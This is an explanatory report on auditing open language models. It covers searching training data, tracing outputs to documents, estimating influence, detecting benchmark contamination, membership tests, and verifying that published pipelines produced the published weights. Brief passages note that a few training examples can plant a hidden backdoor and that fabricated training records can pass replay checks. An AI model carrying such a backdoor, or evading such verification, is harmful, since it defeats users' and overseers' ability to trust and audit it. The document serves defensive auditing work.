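Whether an auditor should test the checkpoints or only the finished model depends on who will use the result. A hospital deciding whether Apertus refuses too many reasonable questions needs a good test of the finished model, and the checkpoints would add little. Developers who want to fix the problem need the checkpoints to find the stage where it appeared. They can then rerun that stage in half a day with different prompts or a different judge, instead of adding another round of training to correct the last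 one.

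## Training data: searching it and tracing outputs back to it

Checkpoints can show an auditor when a behaviour appeared, and the training data from that period may show why. In one auditing game, access to the training data determined which teams succeeded. At the launch of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues promised "full traceability back to training data". But developers publish data in several forms, some of which allow much less tracing than others.

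### Data, links, recipes and summaries

| What the developer publishes | What an auditor can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The data itself | Whether a text is in it, how often, and from which source | The files may be too large for a small group to store and search |
| A list of links or dataset names | Which sources the developer chose, and their contents while they stay online | Pages change and disappear |
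| A recipe for rebuilding the data | How the developer selected and filtered documents | The rebuilt data may contain different documents |
| A summary | Whether the developer's general statements fit other evidence | It can't settle whether a particular document was in the data |

A recipe is often enough to find the limits of a claim, such as the Apertus team's claim to have excluded opted-out documents. Hernández-Cano and colleagues ranked websites by how much text they contributed, then checked the robots.txt files, as of January 2025, of the top million English and top million non-English domains. If a site blocked AI crawlers, they removed all its text, including copies made before the block. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the non-English tokens. If a site had gone offline or had no robots.txt file, they kept its text.

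A small website outside both lists could therefore have opted out without the filter catching it. An auditor can spot this gap from the recipe, but would need the data to count the documents that got through. The recipe also shows what kinds of personal data may remain, though an auditor would need the data to check. The team's program replaced email addresses, IP addresses and international bank account numbers with markers, so an auditor might start by searching for phone numbers and home addresses.

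### When links die or a dataset disappears

An auditor who rebuilds a dataset from links should report how many of the links still work. If a fifth are dead, a search that finds nothing has covered only four fifths of the list. If the developer published a hash of each page alongside its link, the auditor can also count the pages that have changed.

Whole datasets can disappear too. EleutherAI released the Pile, an 825-gigabyte text collection, in 2020 and later used it to train Pythia. Its Books3 portion contained nearly 200,000 books from a pirate website. In 2023, hosts took copies down after receiving copyright notices from the Danish group Rights Alliance. Pythia's weights and checkpoints stayed public, but a new auditor could no longer get the full training data from an official source.

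Outsiders still had some access to the Pile. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) offered a public search page for the Pile and other collections, where anyone could count how often a phrase appears without downloading the text. Parts of the Pile also still circulate, and *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) used a public copy containing 79,046 scientific papers from it. A search page is a sensible compromise for data that a developer can't legally distribute, though auditors have to trust whoever runs it.

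### Searching trillions of tokens

Reading a whole corpus for every query would take too long, so search programs build an index first. Infini-gram uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there.

Take a corpus of six words, "the cat sat on the mat", with positions numbered from 0. Its suffix array is the middle column of this table:

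| Row | Position | Text starting there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | cat sat on the mat |
| 2 | 5 | mat |
| 3 | 3 | on the mat |
| 4 | 2 | sat on the mat |
| 5 | 0 | the cat sat on the mat |
| 6 | 4 | the mat |

All the occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in this list. The word "the" begins rows 5 and 6, so it occurs twice, at positions 0 and 4. To find those rows, the program checks the middle of the list, works out whether the phrase comes earlier or later in alphabetical order, and discards the other half. It repeats this with the remaining half. Because each step halves the list, finding a place among 4.6 trillion positions takes about 42 steps.

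The index needs seven bytes per token, two for the token and five for its place in the list. For a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, it took up about 10 terabytes, and one machine with 128 processor cores built it in two days. The program could count a phrase's occurrences in under 20 milliseconds on average, without a GPU. At the same rate of seven bytes per token, an index of the 15 trillion tokens used for the first Apertus models would need about 105 terabytes of storage, which is a lot for a small research group but costs much less than training a model.

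### How OLMoTrace matches a reply to documents

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, used this index to build a tool that takes a model's reply and finds passages of it in the training data. For the largest OLMo 2 model, it searches 3.2 billion documents from every stage of training. An average reply of 458 tokens takes about 4.5 seconds. The tool works in five steps:

1. For each word in the reply, it finds the longest passage starting there that also appears in the training data. It drops passages that lie inside longer ones, and a passage can't continue past a full stop or line break.
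2. It keeps the most unusual passages, judging by how rare their tokens are. The number it keeps is 5% of the number of tokens in the reply, or 23 passages for an average reply.
3. It fetches up to ten documents for each passage, choosing at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping passages into one highlight and combines extracts from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents with BM25, a standard keyword-search score, by how well they match the user's prompt and the reply.

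Suppose a model trained on the six-word corpus replies "on the cat sat". Starting from "on", the program finds where "on the cat sat" would go in the sorted list, which is between rows 2 and 3. The longest match is always in an adjacent row. Here it is in row 3, "on the mat", which shares the words "on the". Starting from "the", the longest match is "the cat sat". The matches starting from "cat" and "sat" are part of that one, so the program drops them.

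If the second step keeps both remaining passages, the fourth step merges them because they share the word "the". The tool then highlights "on the cat sat" as a single passage, although the phrase appears nowhere in the corpus. An auditor should therefore open the documents rather than rely on the highlighting.

A sentence in a real reply can also match the training data only in pieces. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) traces a short biography of the singer Celine Dion. One matching passage ends "when she won the 1988", and another begins "Eurovision Song Contest with the song". Because the tool looks for the longest matches, the break suggests that no training document contains the whole sentence.

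### Why a match does not prove cause

A match shows that a passage was in the training data, not that the model wrote the passage because of that document. For example, when an OLMo model correctly solved a problem from the 2024 AIME, OLMoTrace found one line of the solution in the post-training data. The line calculates that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10. The model might have memorized it, or might have learned the method from thousands of other examples, since anyone who knows the formula would write the same thing. Liu, Blanton and colleagues, who developed OLMoTrace, warn against treating the matched documents as causes of a reply or as evidence that it is true.

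OLMoTrace can also miss the real source if the model changed the wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code after renaming the variables. It did well on extracts of seven tokens, but with extracts longer than 15 tokens it ranked the true source much lower than a competing method did, because each new name broke up the match.

### Estimating a document's influence

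To find causes, an auditor would have to know how the reply would have changed if a document had been missing from the training data. The direct way to find out is to train the model again without it, which nobody can do for billions of documents. Influence functions estimate the answer from the finished model:

influence of document z on reply q = g_q · H⁻¹ g_z

Here g_z is the document's gradient, a list with one number per weight. Each number measures how much the model's error on the document would change if that weight increased slightly. The reply's gradient, g_q, is defined the same way. If the two lists point in similar directions, learning from the document probably also made the reply more likely. H, the Hessian, measures how the gradients change as the weights change. Multiplying the document's gradient by the inverse of H estimates how much the weights would differ without the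 document.

The Hessian has a row and a column for every weight, so for a model with a billion weights it contains a billion billion numbers. Practical methods replace it with something much smaller or leave it out. The formula also assumes that training has reached a point of minimum error, which is rarely true of language models.

Even checking the estimates takes a lot of computation. *LoRIF* (2026) measured the true effect of removing 50 training examples, one at a time, from the training data of a version of GPT-2 with roughly 100 million weights. Random variation between runs can hide such small effects, so the experiment used 50 random seeds, for a total of 2,550 training runs. *MAGIC* (2025) reports near-exact predictions of how a model's outputs change with its training data, but the method requires a lot of computation when an auditor wants to study many replies.

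Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested three less compute-intensive methods on small models they had trained on public text. They removed every sentence with a certain property, such as a particular grammatical construction, and trained a second model on the rest. If only the first model learned the construction, they knew it had learned it from the removed sentences. They then checked how many of the ten sentences with the highest influence scores were among the removed sentences.

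For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten results were from the right set. For reflexives such as "The boy hurt himself", the best method reached 30%, while a plain keyword search got all ten right. For facts about the world, the methods reached at most 35%.

Some of the apparent mistakes may be real influences. For a fact such as Paris being the capital of France, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two places, and 19% mentioned both. Sindlinger and colleagues removed the sentences that mentioned both and many that mentioned only the rarer name, and the model's accuracy on such facts fell by only 3.2 points. This suggests that models learn facts partly from text that never states them.

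Repeated facts are also harder to trace. If ten documents state the same fact, removing any one of them changes the model very little, so each may get a low score even though the model learned the fact from them. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) used invented facts, which a model could learn only from the documents provided, and found that both repetition and distracting documents made the methods less accurate.

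At present, influence scores are best used to shortlist documents, which an auditor can then test as a group by training a branch without them. Published checkpoints can also reduce the compute needed to estimate influence. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses checkpoints from an existing run to do this without any retraining.

### Searching for test questions

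Contamination is easier to investigate, because the auditor already has the test questions and can search the data for them. In a typical check, the Agaram team (Kumaresan and colleagues) split each test item into overlapping 13-token windows and counted how many appeared anywhere in the pretraining data. They called an item clean if fewer than 5% of its windows did. On FLORES, a translation test, the released model scored 56.9 for English to Tamil on the full set and 56.6 on the 887 clean sentence pairs, so copied sentences explain very little of the score.

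The method can't check items shorter than 13 tokens, and it can be falsely reassuring when the training data shares material with a test other than the questions themselves. Agaram's data contained none of the prompts in one instruction-following test, but it did contain the test's standard instructions, such as a request for "at least 3 placeholders represented by square brackets", in Tamil translation. The team warn that the model's score on that test may be too high.

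The method also fails when a question has been reworded. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a random 1% of its pretraining data for tasks equivalent to test questions. They converted each text to an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and had a language model judge the closest matches. Computing the embeddings took two days on eight GPUs.

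They found equivalents for 76% of the problems in a CodeForces programming test and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. Ai2's own filter would have removed only 5.8% of the CodeForces matches and 0.1% of the MBPP ones. They also found at least 49.5% of the test questions from ZebraLogic, a logic benchmark, copied word for word into a reinforcement-learning dataset. Ai2 has since fixed this error.

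The ZebraLogic result is clear contamination, but the MBPP result is harder to interpret. One MBPP exercise is to flatten a nested list, a task so common that any large collection of code will include a solution. A model that learned from it has arguably just learned to program. Spiesberger and colleagues reply that such duplicates can raise scores on the rest of a benchmark without improving related skills. When they added artificial duplicates of questions from MuSR, a reasoning test, at a realistic rate of 4 per 10,000 training examples, scores on other MuSR questions rose by 10 to 11 points. However, they found no natural duplicates of MuSR in the data they searched, so the experiment doesn't show how much this kind of contamination inflated Olmo 3's published scores.

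### The dispute over Qwen's mathematics scores

In 2025, Shao and colleagues reported that training with rewards unrelated to the right answer produced gains mainly in Alibaba's Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models whose training data outsiders couldn't search. Even random rewards raised Qwen2.5's mathematics scores, but they did little for Meta's Llama models. The researchers thought that training was strengthening Qwen's useful habit of working through problems by writing code, which it already had before the training.

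In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that the models' training data contained test problems. To check, they gave the models the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a popular set of 500 mathematics problems, and asked them to complete the rest.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: rest of problem reproduced exactly | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
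| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

Qwen also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems without seeing the end of each one. Mathematical ability can't explain how a model reproduces the exact wording of a question, and Qwen's success vanished on tests published after its release. This is very strong evidence that the model had memorized many of the problems.

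The evidence that memorization caused the gains from random rewards is weaker. Wu and colleagues generated new problems made of long arithmetic expressions and found that only correct rewards reliably improved Qwen's results on them. This fits the memorization explanation, but these problems also differ from competition problems in other ways, and the habit that Shao and colleagues described might not help with them. Part of the improvement on MATH-500 also came from the model adapting to the prompt format.

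Similar signs have since appeared in newer models. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found that Qwen3-8B improved a lot after training with incorrect rewards, while Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B did not. Outsiders can't tell how often the test problems appeared in Qwen's data, at which stage of training, or whether they came with solutions. Wu and colleagues suggest that the problems came from public code repositories that store benchmarks with their answers. A search of the data would quickly confirm or rule this out.

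To check their own model for contamination, Ettinger and colleagues at Ai2 ran the random-reward experiment on the Olmo 3 base model, training it with rewards unrelated to the quality of its answers. Its scores didn't improve on any of their benchmarks, which they present as a sign that they had removed test questions from the earlier training data. This is useful evidence but not proof, since a contaminated model might fail to improve for some other reason. The experiment also started from the base model, so it could not have revealed the ZebraLogic questions in the later reinforcement-learning data. Spiesberger and colleagues found those because the dataset was public.

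Open models also help researchers test methods for detecting contamination in closed ones. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) tried its detector on two Olmo models whose developers had disclosed training them on the MATH benchmark's practice problems. The detector's confidence was 99.2% for the Olmo 3 model, but only 87.9% for the Olmo 2 model on the same measure.

A test like the one Wu and colleagues used would be less informative for Apertus. Hernández-Cano and colleagues left 2% of tokens out of the error calculation during pretraining, which makes it hard for the model to memorize long passages. If Apertus can't complete a test question, the question may still have been in its training data.

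### Personal data, passwords and illegal material

In 2025, the company Truffle Security searched a month of Common Crawl, the web archive used in most pretraining datasets, and found 11,908 passwords and access keys that still worked. Such keys have recognizable formats, so a program can find and test them. Developers filter Common Crawl before training, so an auditor would have to repeat the search on a model's training data to know whether any of the keys remained.

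Illegal images require a different method, because auditors usually can't lawfully look at them. In 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory compared LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion image links, with databases of hashes of known child sexual abuse images. He reported 3,226 suspected cases, and outside organizations confirmed 1,008 of them. LAION withdrew the list and released a new version in 2024 with 2,236 links removed.

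Personal data comes in so many forms that auditors often have to inspect samples. In 2025, Hong and colleagues examined about 0.1% of CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion captioned images. They found thousands of images containing personal information, including identity documents and more than 800 job applications that they could link to real people. They estimated that the full collection contains hundreds of millions of such images, counting faces as personal information.

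### How many documents to sample

A sample works well for common problems and badly for rare ones. If a fraction p of documents is bad, the probability that n random samples miss all of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the auditor needs this probability to be 0.05, which gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, when p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p.

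| Share of bad documents | Samples needed | Bad documents in a corpus of 3.2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 32 million |
| 4 in 10,000 | 7,500 | 1.28 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 3,200 |

These figures apply only if the reviewer recognizes every bad document. In the second case, a reviewer who catches only 70% of them needs about 10,700 samples instead of 7,500.

By the same formula, an auditor who reads 7,500 random documents and finds nothing wrong can be 95% confident that fewer than about 4 in 10,000 documents are bad. In a corpus of 3.2 billion documents, that could still be more than a million bad ones. An exact search is therefore better for anything the auditor can describe as a piece of text or a pattern. Sampling is more useful for problems the auditor can recognize only by reading, though a reader can still miss data that looks innocent but has harmful effects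 on a model.

### Who wrote the data: the Agaram case

Reading a document may not reveal who wrote it. Kumaresan and colleagues allowed closed models such as Claude and GPT to write the user's side of Agaram's training conversations, but not the assistant's replies. An audit they published in October 2026 found that OpenAI's Codex had helped write the user's side of 1,056 conversations for an earlier chat version, as the rule allowed. But Claude had rewritten 37 lines, including some of the assistant's answers, in a set of 122 question-and-answer pairs about the model's identity. The team did not use those pairs for the released model.

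They found more text from closed models earlier in training. The last phase of the base model's pretraining included all of two public datasets, Tamil translations of Alpaca and Orca, whose creators had used closed models to produce them. The released chat model was built on that base model. The rule therefore held for the released model's fine-tuning replies, but text from closed models still contributed to its training.

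To find this, the team had to trace each dataset back to the people and programs that made it. A search for copied passages would not have found it, because nothing in the text identifies the author. An outsider could trace the two public datasets the same way, but would have to trust the team about the 37 lines, because finding them requires the team's own records.

### Membership tests for secret data

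If the developer keeps the training data secret, an auditor can try a membership test, which uses the model's behaviour to infer whether a document was in that data. Models usually assign higher probabilities to text they were trained on, but they also assign high probabilities to simple or familiar text, so the two are hard to tell apart.

In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated the 50-billion-token mid-training stage of OLMo 2 1B with Ai2's settings and data, in the same order, but replaced some of the text. They prepared 7,814 pairs of similar documents and inserted one from each pair, chosen by coin flip. They compared the resulting model with Ai2's published one, whose training differed only in the replaced passages.

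In the main group of documents, which the model saw only once, insertion raised the average probability of each token by about 2%, too little to identify most of them. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unseen documents, the test caught 3.8% of the inserted ones. If an auditor tested 10,000 documents, of which 100 were in the training data, the test would flag about 4 of those 100 and 99 of the others, so nearly all the flagged documents would be false positives.

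Better calibration for each type of document raised the detection rate to as much as 31.4%. But even the 3.8% rate required comparing the model with an otherwise identical one that hadn't been trained on the documents, and an outside auditor would never have that second model. Tests that used only the model being audited did little better than chance. Repetition made detection much easier, and most documents became identifiable after the model had been trained on them four to eight times.

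Collections are also easier to detect than single documents, because many weak signals add up. With the same ideal comparison model, 13 pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on a collection. When the comparison model was instead retrained from the public recipe with a different data order, 14 pairs were enough. With only the checkpoint from before mid-training, the auditor would need 87 pairs.

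All these tests need comparable documents that the model definitely didn't see. Training also raised the probability of scientific papers that Banaei and colleagues never inserted into the training data, because the model had trained on similar papers. This increase was larger than the additional increase from inserting a paper. Without a matched comparison, an auditor could easily mistake familiarity with a subject for evidence of copying.

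Niu and colleagues' method tests whether single documents, whole collections or lists of suspected documents were in a model's training data, and it limits the expected share of false positives. That limit depends on having a suitable set of documents that were not used in training. For scientific papers, they used papers that the Pile's creators had deliberately held back from training. For books, they compared titles published by 2021 with titles from 2023, so the test may partly have detected differences between older and newer books.

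With open data, an auditor can usually check whether a text was in the training set. Before their experiment, Banaei and colleagues searched 8.3 tebibytes of Ai2's published data for passages of 40 or more words that also appeared in their supposedly unseen documents. They replaced the 156 documents that had such overlaps.

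## Training code and logs: checking that the published pipeline made the published model

Searching a dataset reveals something about a model only if the model was trained on that dataset, and an ordinary release contains no proof that it was. A developer could publish a different dataset, or leave a few documents out of the published version, and nothing in the release would look wrong. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) points out that a few examples can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers.

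Honest mistakes can also cause a model to differ from its documentation. EleutherAI's pythia-2.8b-deduped is supposed to have been trained on a copy of the Pile without duplicate documents. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* found very strong statistical evidence that EleutherAI trained it on the ordinary Pile instead. Researchers often use this model to study how training works.

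The most direct check is to run the published code on the published data and see whether the same weights come out.

### What an exact rerun needs

For the weights to match exactly, the auditor has to recreate much more than the code and the data.

| What the auditor needs | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The data in its exact order | Each update depends on which text comes next, and with ordinary software the order can change with the number of GPUs |
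| Random seeds and the program that uses them | CPUs, NVIDIA GPUs and Apple GPUs produce different random numbers from the same seed |
| Software versions | A new library or driver may do the same calculation in a different way |
| The type, number and arrangement of GPUs | These affect the order in which the machines add numbers up |
| A record of restarts | The auditor has to resume from the same states at the same steps |
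| A record of manual changes | Staff may change a setting or skip some data during the run |

Large training runs rarely finish without interruption. According to figures from Xu and colleagues, the three main pretraining stages of Apertus 1.5 70B ran in 101 segments, because jobs failed and the team could use the supercomputer only at certain times. The operating system and the GPU driver also changed during the project. To repeat the run exactly, an auditor would need to know which versions each segment used.

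### Why the order of addition changes the result

Computers do most of this arithmetic in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after each operation. As a result, the order of addition can change the total. For example, suppose a computer that keeps three digits adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 is 100.8, which rounds to 101.

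Each matrix multiplication in a language model adds up thousands of products. A GPU splits each long sum among many small processors, and different GPUs split it differently, which causes tiny differences in rounding. Because each training step starts from the previous step's weights, the weights of two runs gradually diverge.

*CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on Qwen3-8B-Base. Repeating a training run on two GPUs gave identical results, but splitting the model across four GPUs did not. Moving from two GPUs to four changed 18 times as many predicted tokens with MXFP4, a 4-bit format that makes training cheaper, as with the common 16-bit format BF16. Exact reruns may therefore get harder as developers adopt cheaper formats.

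### Bitwise reproducible training

Some training software guarantees bit-for-bit identical results if the user repeats a run with the same configuration. *Levanter* (Hall, Zhou and Liang, 2023) introduced a Stanford University program that does this even when a run stops and restarts from a checkpoint. Rhyner and colleagues list a slowdown of only 2% for a similar guarantee in NVIDIA's Megatron Core. But such guarantees generally don't extend to different hardware, so an auditor may need the same kind of GPUs in the same arrangement as the developer.

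In August 2026, SeaWolf-AI announced a more ambitious release, Aether-7B-5Attn, with its data recipe, training code, settings, logs and some checkpoints. It described the model as "reproducible byte-for-byte". Commenters checked whether they could download the files, and one found that the base model was still behind an access gate, which the developer then removed. No commenter reported rerunning the training.

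The checkpoints may not be enough for a partial rerun either. Each is about 13 GB, which is enough to store the model's 6.59 billion weights at two bytes each but not the optimizer state as well. So an auditor probably can't resume the run exactly from any of them, and would have to start from the beginning to test the claim.

The most complete attempt so far is Open-1B, which the company Gensyn released in September 2026. Donaghy and colleagues trained this 1.61-billion-weight model on 400 billion tokens. Their software adds numbers in the same order on every supported type of hardware and removes other differences between chips. Apple GPUs, for example, treat extremely small numbers as zero, so the software makes every other chip do the same. It also keeps the data in the same order regardless of the number of GPUs.

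Gensyn published the data, a checkpoint every 100 steps, and a hash of the model's state at every step. To check one step, an auditor's computer:

1. loads the model as it was before the step
2. rebuilds the batch of text that the original cluster used
3. does the work of all 48 original GPUs, one after another, and combines their results in the original order
4. updates the weights
5. compares the hash of the new state with the published one.

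The computer can be an ordinary one, including a Mac or a machine with a consumer GPU.

Checking all 80,957 steps this way would take a single GPU more than three years. Most steps took the cluster about 28 seconds, and the same work would take one GPU of the same type roughly 20 minutes. An auditor who wants to check a step between two checkpoints probably also has to replay the steps before it. Donaghy and colleagues therefore hope that many people will each check a few steps. The guarantee is complete only if together they cover the whole run.

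Exact reproducibility also made training about five times slower than with standard software. The run took 27.8 days, while the same cluster would have finished in about four days at the speed measured for ordinary PyTorch. Partly for this reason, Gensyn used only a tenth as much text as Ai2 did for OLMo 2 1B, and Open-1B's average benchmark score is 25.4, compared with 31.9 for Ai2's model. The arithmetic library is proprietary, so auditors have to rely on Gensyn's own software to check its work. The release covers only a base model, without post-training.

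Rhyner and colleagues have since found a faster approach. If a computer has enough digits to hold a sum without rounding, the order of addition doesn't matter. In the example above, a computer with four digits would get 100.8 either way. In their tests of matrix multiplication in MXFP4, the 24 binary digits that GPUs normally use for these sums were enough for 99.2% of the results. Their method, CertiSum, identifies results that are certain to be exact and recalculates the others with slower, exact arithmetic. Over 200 training steps, it produced identical models on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs. It slowed training by 12% to 61% with larger inputs, and by up to 77% with smaller ones. The test was short, but the slowdown is small enough that a developer could consider using CertiSum for a full release.

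### What a full rerun costs

| Training run | GPUs and time | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Olmicro 275M, pretraining | 8 for about a day | 192 |
| Olmicro 2.7B, pretraining | 128 for about a week | 21,504 |
| Open-1B | 48 for 27.8 days | 32,000 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B, continued pretraining | 1,024 for about 9 days | 225,000 |
| Apertus 1.5 70B, continued pretraining | 2,048 for about a month | 1,500,000 |

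The Olmicro figures are based on the training times Ai2 gives. The GPUs differ in speed, so the table shows only the rough scale. A group with 128 GPUs would need about 16 months to repeat the continued pretraining of Apertus 1.5 70B. That excludes the original Apertus 1.0 pretraining, which used more than four times as much energy as the continued pretraining of both 1.5 models.

Even an auditor who can afford to rerun the training may not get the same weights. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a proposal for monitoring large training runs, notes that hardware noise makes two runs diverge even when they use the same sequence of updates. The rerun would then produce a similar model, which shows that the recipe works but not that it produced the published weights.

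This is less of a problem for the smallest Olmicro model. A university group could train it several times and see how much the results vary. If the published model falls well outside that range, something is missing from the release. If it falls inside, the recipe is probably accurate, though a few undisclosed training documents might not change the results enough to notice.

### Replaying part of the run

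Auditors can save compute by checking only a short stretch of training. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) describes the basic method. The auditor starts from a published checkpoint, continues training on the data the developer used next, and compares the result with the next published checkpoint.

Call the first checkpoint W_t and the one k steps later W_{t+k}. If the auditor's replay ends at W′, it passes when

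‖W′ − W_{t+k}‖ / ‖W_{t+k} − W_t‖ < δ

The double bars stand for the distance between two sets of weights, and δ is the tolerance. The numerator is the distance between the replay's final weights and the published checkpoint, and the denominator is how far the weights moved during those steps. If the weights moved by 2 and the replay ended 0.01 away from the published checkpoint, the error is 0.5%, so the replay would pass with a tolerance of 1%.

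*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) developed this into a way for developers to prove that they had trained a model themselves. It sets the tolerance above the error in an honest replay but below the distance between two separate training runs with the same settings, both of which the auditor can measure. This works only for short stretches of training, because hardware noise builds up with every step and an honest replay could eventually end as far from the checkpoint as a separate run would.

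The distance between checkpoints matters for the same reason. *OVIG* (2026), a later system of this kind, divides training into equal intervals and lets the user choose their length. Shorter intervals locate a problem more precisely but require the developer to store more checkpoints.

The main weakness of replaying training is the tolerance for small differences, which also allows small dishonest changes. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher et al., 2026) cites research showing that a dishonest developer can make a false record that passes this kind of check, using fewer resources than honest training. A successful replay is therefore good evidence that the developer didn't publish the wrong dataset by accident, but weaker evidence against deliberate fraud. Bitwise reproducible training avoids the problem because the tolerance can be zero.

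A replay also covers only the stretches that the auditor chooses. As with sampling documents, random checks work well only if the problem is common. If 10% of the stretches are false, 29 checks give a 95% chance of picking at least one false stretch. But if the developer altered only one of 1,000 stretches, the auditor would have to check 950 for the same chance. The developer must also not know in advance which stretches the auditor will choose. A public release makes this easy, because the developer has to publish the checkpoints before anyone chooses what to replay.

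Nguyen and colleagues tested random replays on 2,700 runs of small neural networks with 100,000 to 500,000 weights, including some runs they had tampered with and others they had fabricated. They also tried to identify dishonest runs from statistics about each training step. This worked for heavy tampering, but fabricated runs that copied genuine statistics looked as normal as honest ones, and only replaying the training caught them. The system wrongly rejected up to 4.4% of honest runs. The replays themselves took under 1.5 seconds, but checking a submission took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as training the model once, mostly because the verifier also trained a model for comparison. That would be impractical for a large language model.

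*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) proposes proof-of-training-data, a different way to reduce the computation needed. The auditor replays only a few stretches of training and uses quicker tests for the rest. These tests rely on a model briefly memorizing the text it was just trained on, so a checkpoint should show signs of the data that the developer says came just before it. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, object that a model can memorize all the listed data and still have been trained on other data. In their experiments, the quick tests did not reliably detect added text.

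An auditor can replay a stretch of training only if the developer has published everything the replay needs, so Prelude's last phase can't be replayed for now. For Apertus, the best places to start a replay are the points where the team reset the optimizer.

### Evidence created during training

A developer can make later checks easier by recording evidence while the model trains. Liu and Sharma's system writes a signed record of every update, with short fingerprints of the weights, the optimizer state and the data. It also replays about 1% of the updates, chosen at random. For a model with 2 billion weights, the system slowed training by at most 19% and increased memory use by at most 11%.

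In tests, the system almost always detected data changes large enough to plant a backdoor. But Liu and Sharma spread those changes evenly over the run, which makes them easier for random checks to find. Checking 1% of updates has about a 95% chance of catching changes spread over 300 updates, but only about a 1% chance of catching a change confined to one update.

The system also depends on a protected program that runs on the developer's computers and signs the records. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't alter or imitate this program, which is a big assumption when the developer is the one under suspicion.

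Hardware attestation would rely on the chip maker instead. A processor with a built-in secret key signs a statement of which software it has loaded, and some data-centre GPUs, including NVIDIA's H100, support this. But a signature on the software alone doesn't show what data the software read, so the software would have to record that too.

Zero-knowledge proofs let a developer prove mathematically that a calculation followed certain rules without revealing the private data that went into it. They don't need a trusted program or chip, but producing a proof takes much longer than checking it. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) applies the method to a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small number of weights. Each step takes about 17 to 31 seconds to prove, so 10,000 steps would take about two to four days. A laptop can check the final proof in under a fifth of a second.

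Proving a full training run is much harder. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls it "prohibitively expensive" for models of this type. The paper's system instead proves how well a finished model does on chosen text without revealing its weights, which could be useful for auditing a closed model. Anyone can measure an open-weight model's performance directly, and the proof would not show how the developer trained the model.

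| Method | What it can establish | Reported cost | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-configuration determinism (Megatron Core) | The same set-up gives the same weights | 2% slower training | Not stated |
| Open-1B | Each step followed from the published code and data | 5 to 7 times slower training | 1.61 billion weights |
| CertiSum | The same result on different GPUs | 12% to 77% slower training | 14 billion weights |
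| *Training Witnesses* | Random updates match the signed record | Up to 19% slower training | 2.02 billion weights |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | Each fine-tuning step followed the rules | 17 to 31 seconds per step | Not stated |
| *zkLLMPoT* | A hidden model's result on chosen text | 131 seconds for the operations covered | 13 billion weights |

Liang and colleagues' method works on a finished model, but a developer has to plan for all the others before training starts. None of the methods can show how a developer trained an existing model, such as Apertus 1.5.

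### Testing the weights against the data order

If the developer has published the order of the training data, an auditor can look for traces of that order in the finished weights. Models memorize recent training text best, so the probabilities they assign retain a faint trace of the order. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, from October 2025, introduced this test to find out whether one model derives from another.

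The test has four steps:

1. Take a random sample of sequences from the training data and note when each one appeared.
2. Calculate the logarithm of the probability that the suspect model assigns to each sequence.
3. Subtract the same figure for an unrelated model, because some text is easy for any model to predict.
4. Calculate the Spearman correlation, ρ, between these differences and the training order.

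The Spearman correlation compares two rankings. It is 1 if they agree completely and close to 0 if they are unrelated. If the developer shuffled the data and the suspect model has no connection with the training run, any correlation is due to chance. The auditor can calculate how likely that is from

t = ρ√((n − 2)/(1 − ρ²))

where n is the number of sequences. Real correlations are tiny, usually between 0.001 and 0.1, but a large sample makes up for this. With a million sequences and a correlation of 0.01, t is about 10, and the probability of a result that high by chance is about 10⁻²³. With a correlation of 0.001, t is only 1, which could easily be chance.

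The researchers tested more than 40 models that other people had fine-tuned from Pythia and OLMo. For all but six, the probability of getting such a strong result by chance was about 1 in 100 million or less. Some of the weakest results came from small models that had become much worse at predicting text, which suggests that a developer could hide a model's origin by damaging it. The test also works if the auditor sees only the suspect model's replies, because the auditor can estimate the model's probabilities by collecting repeated replies.

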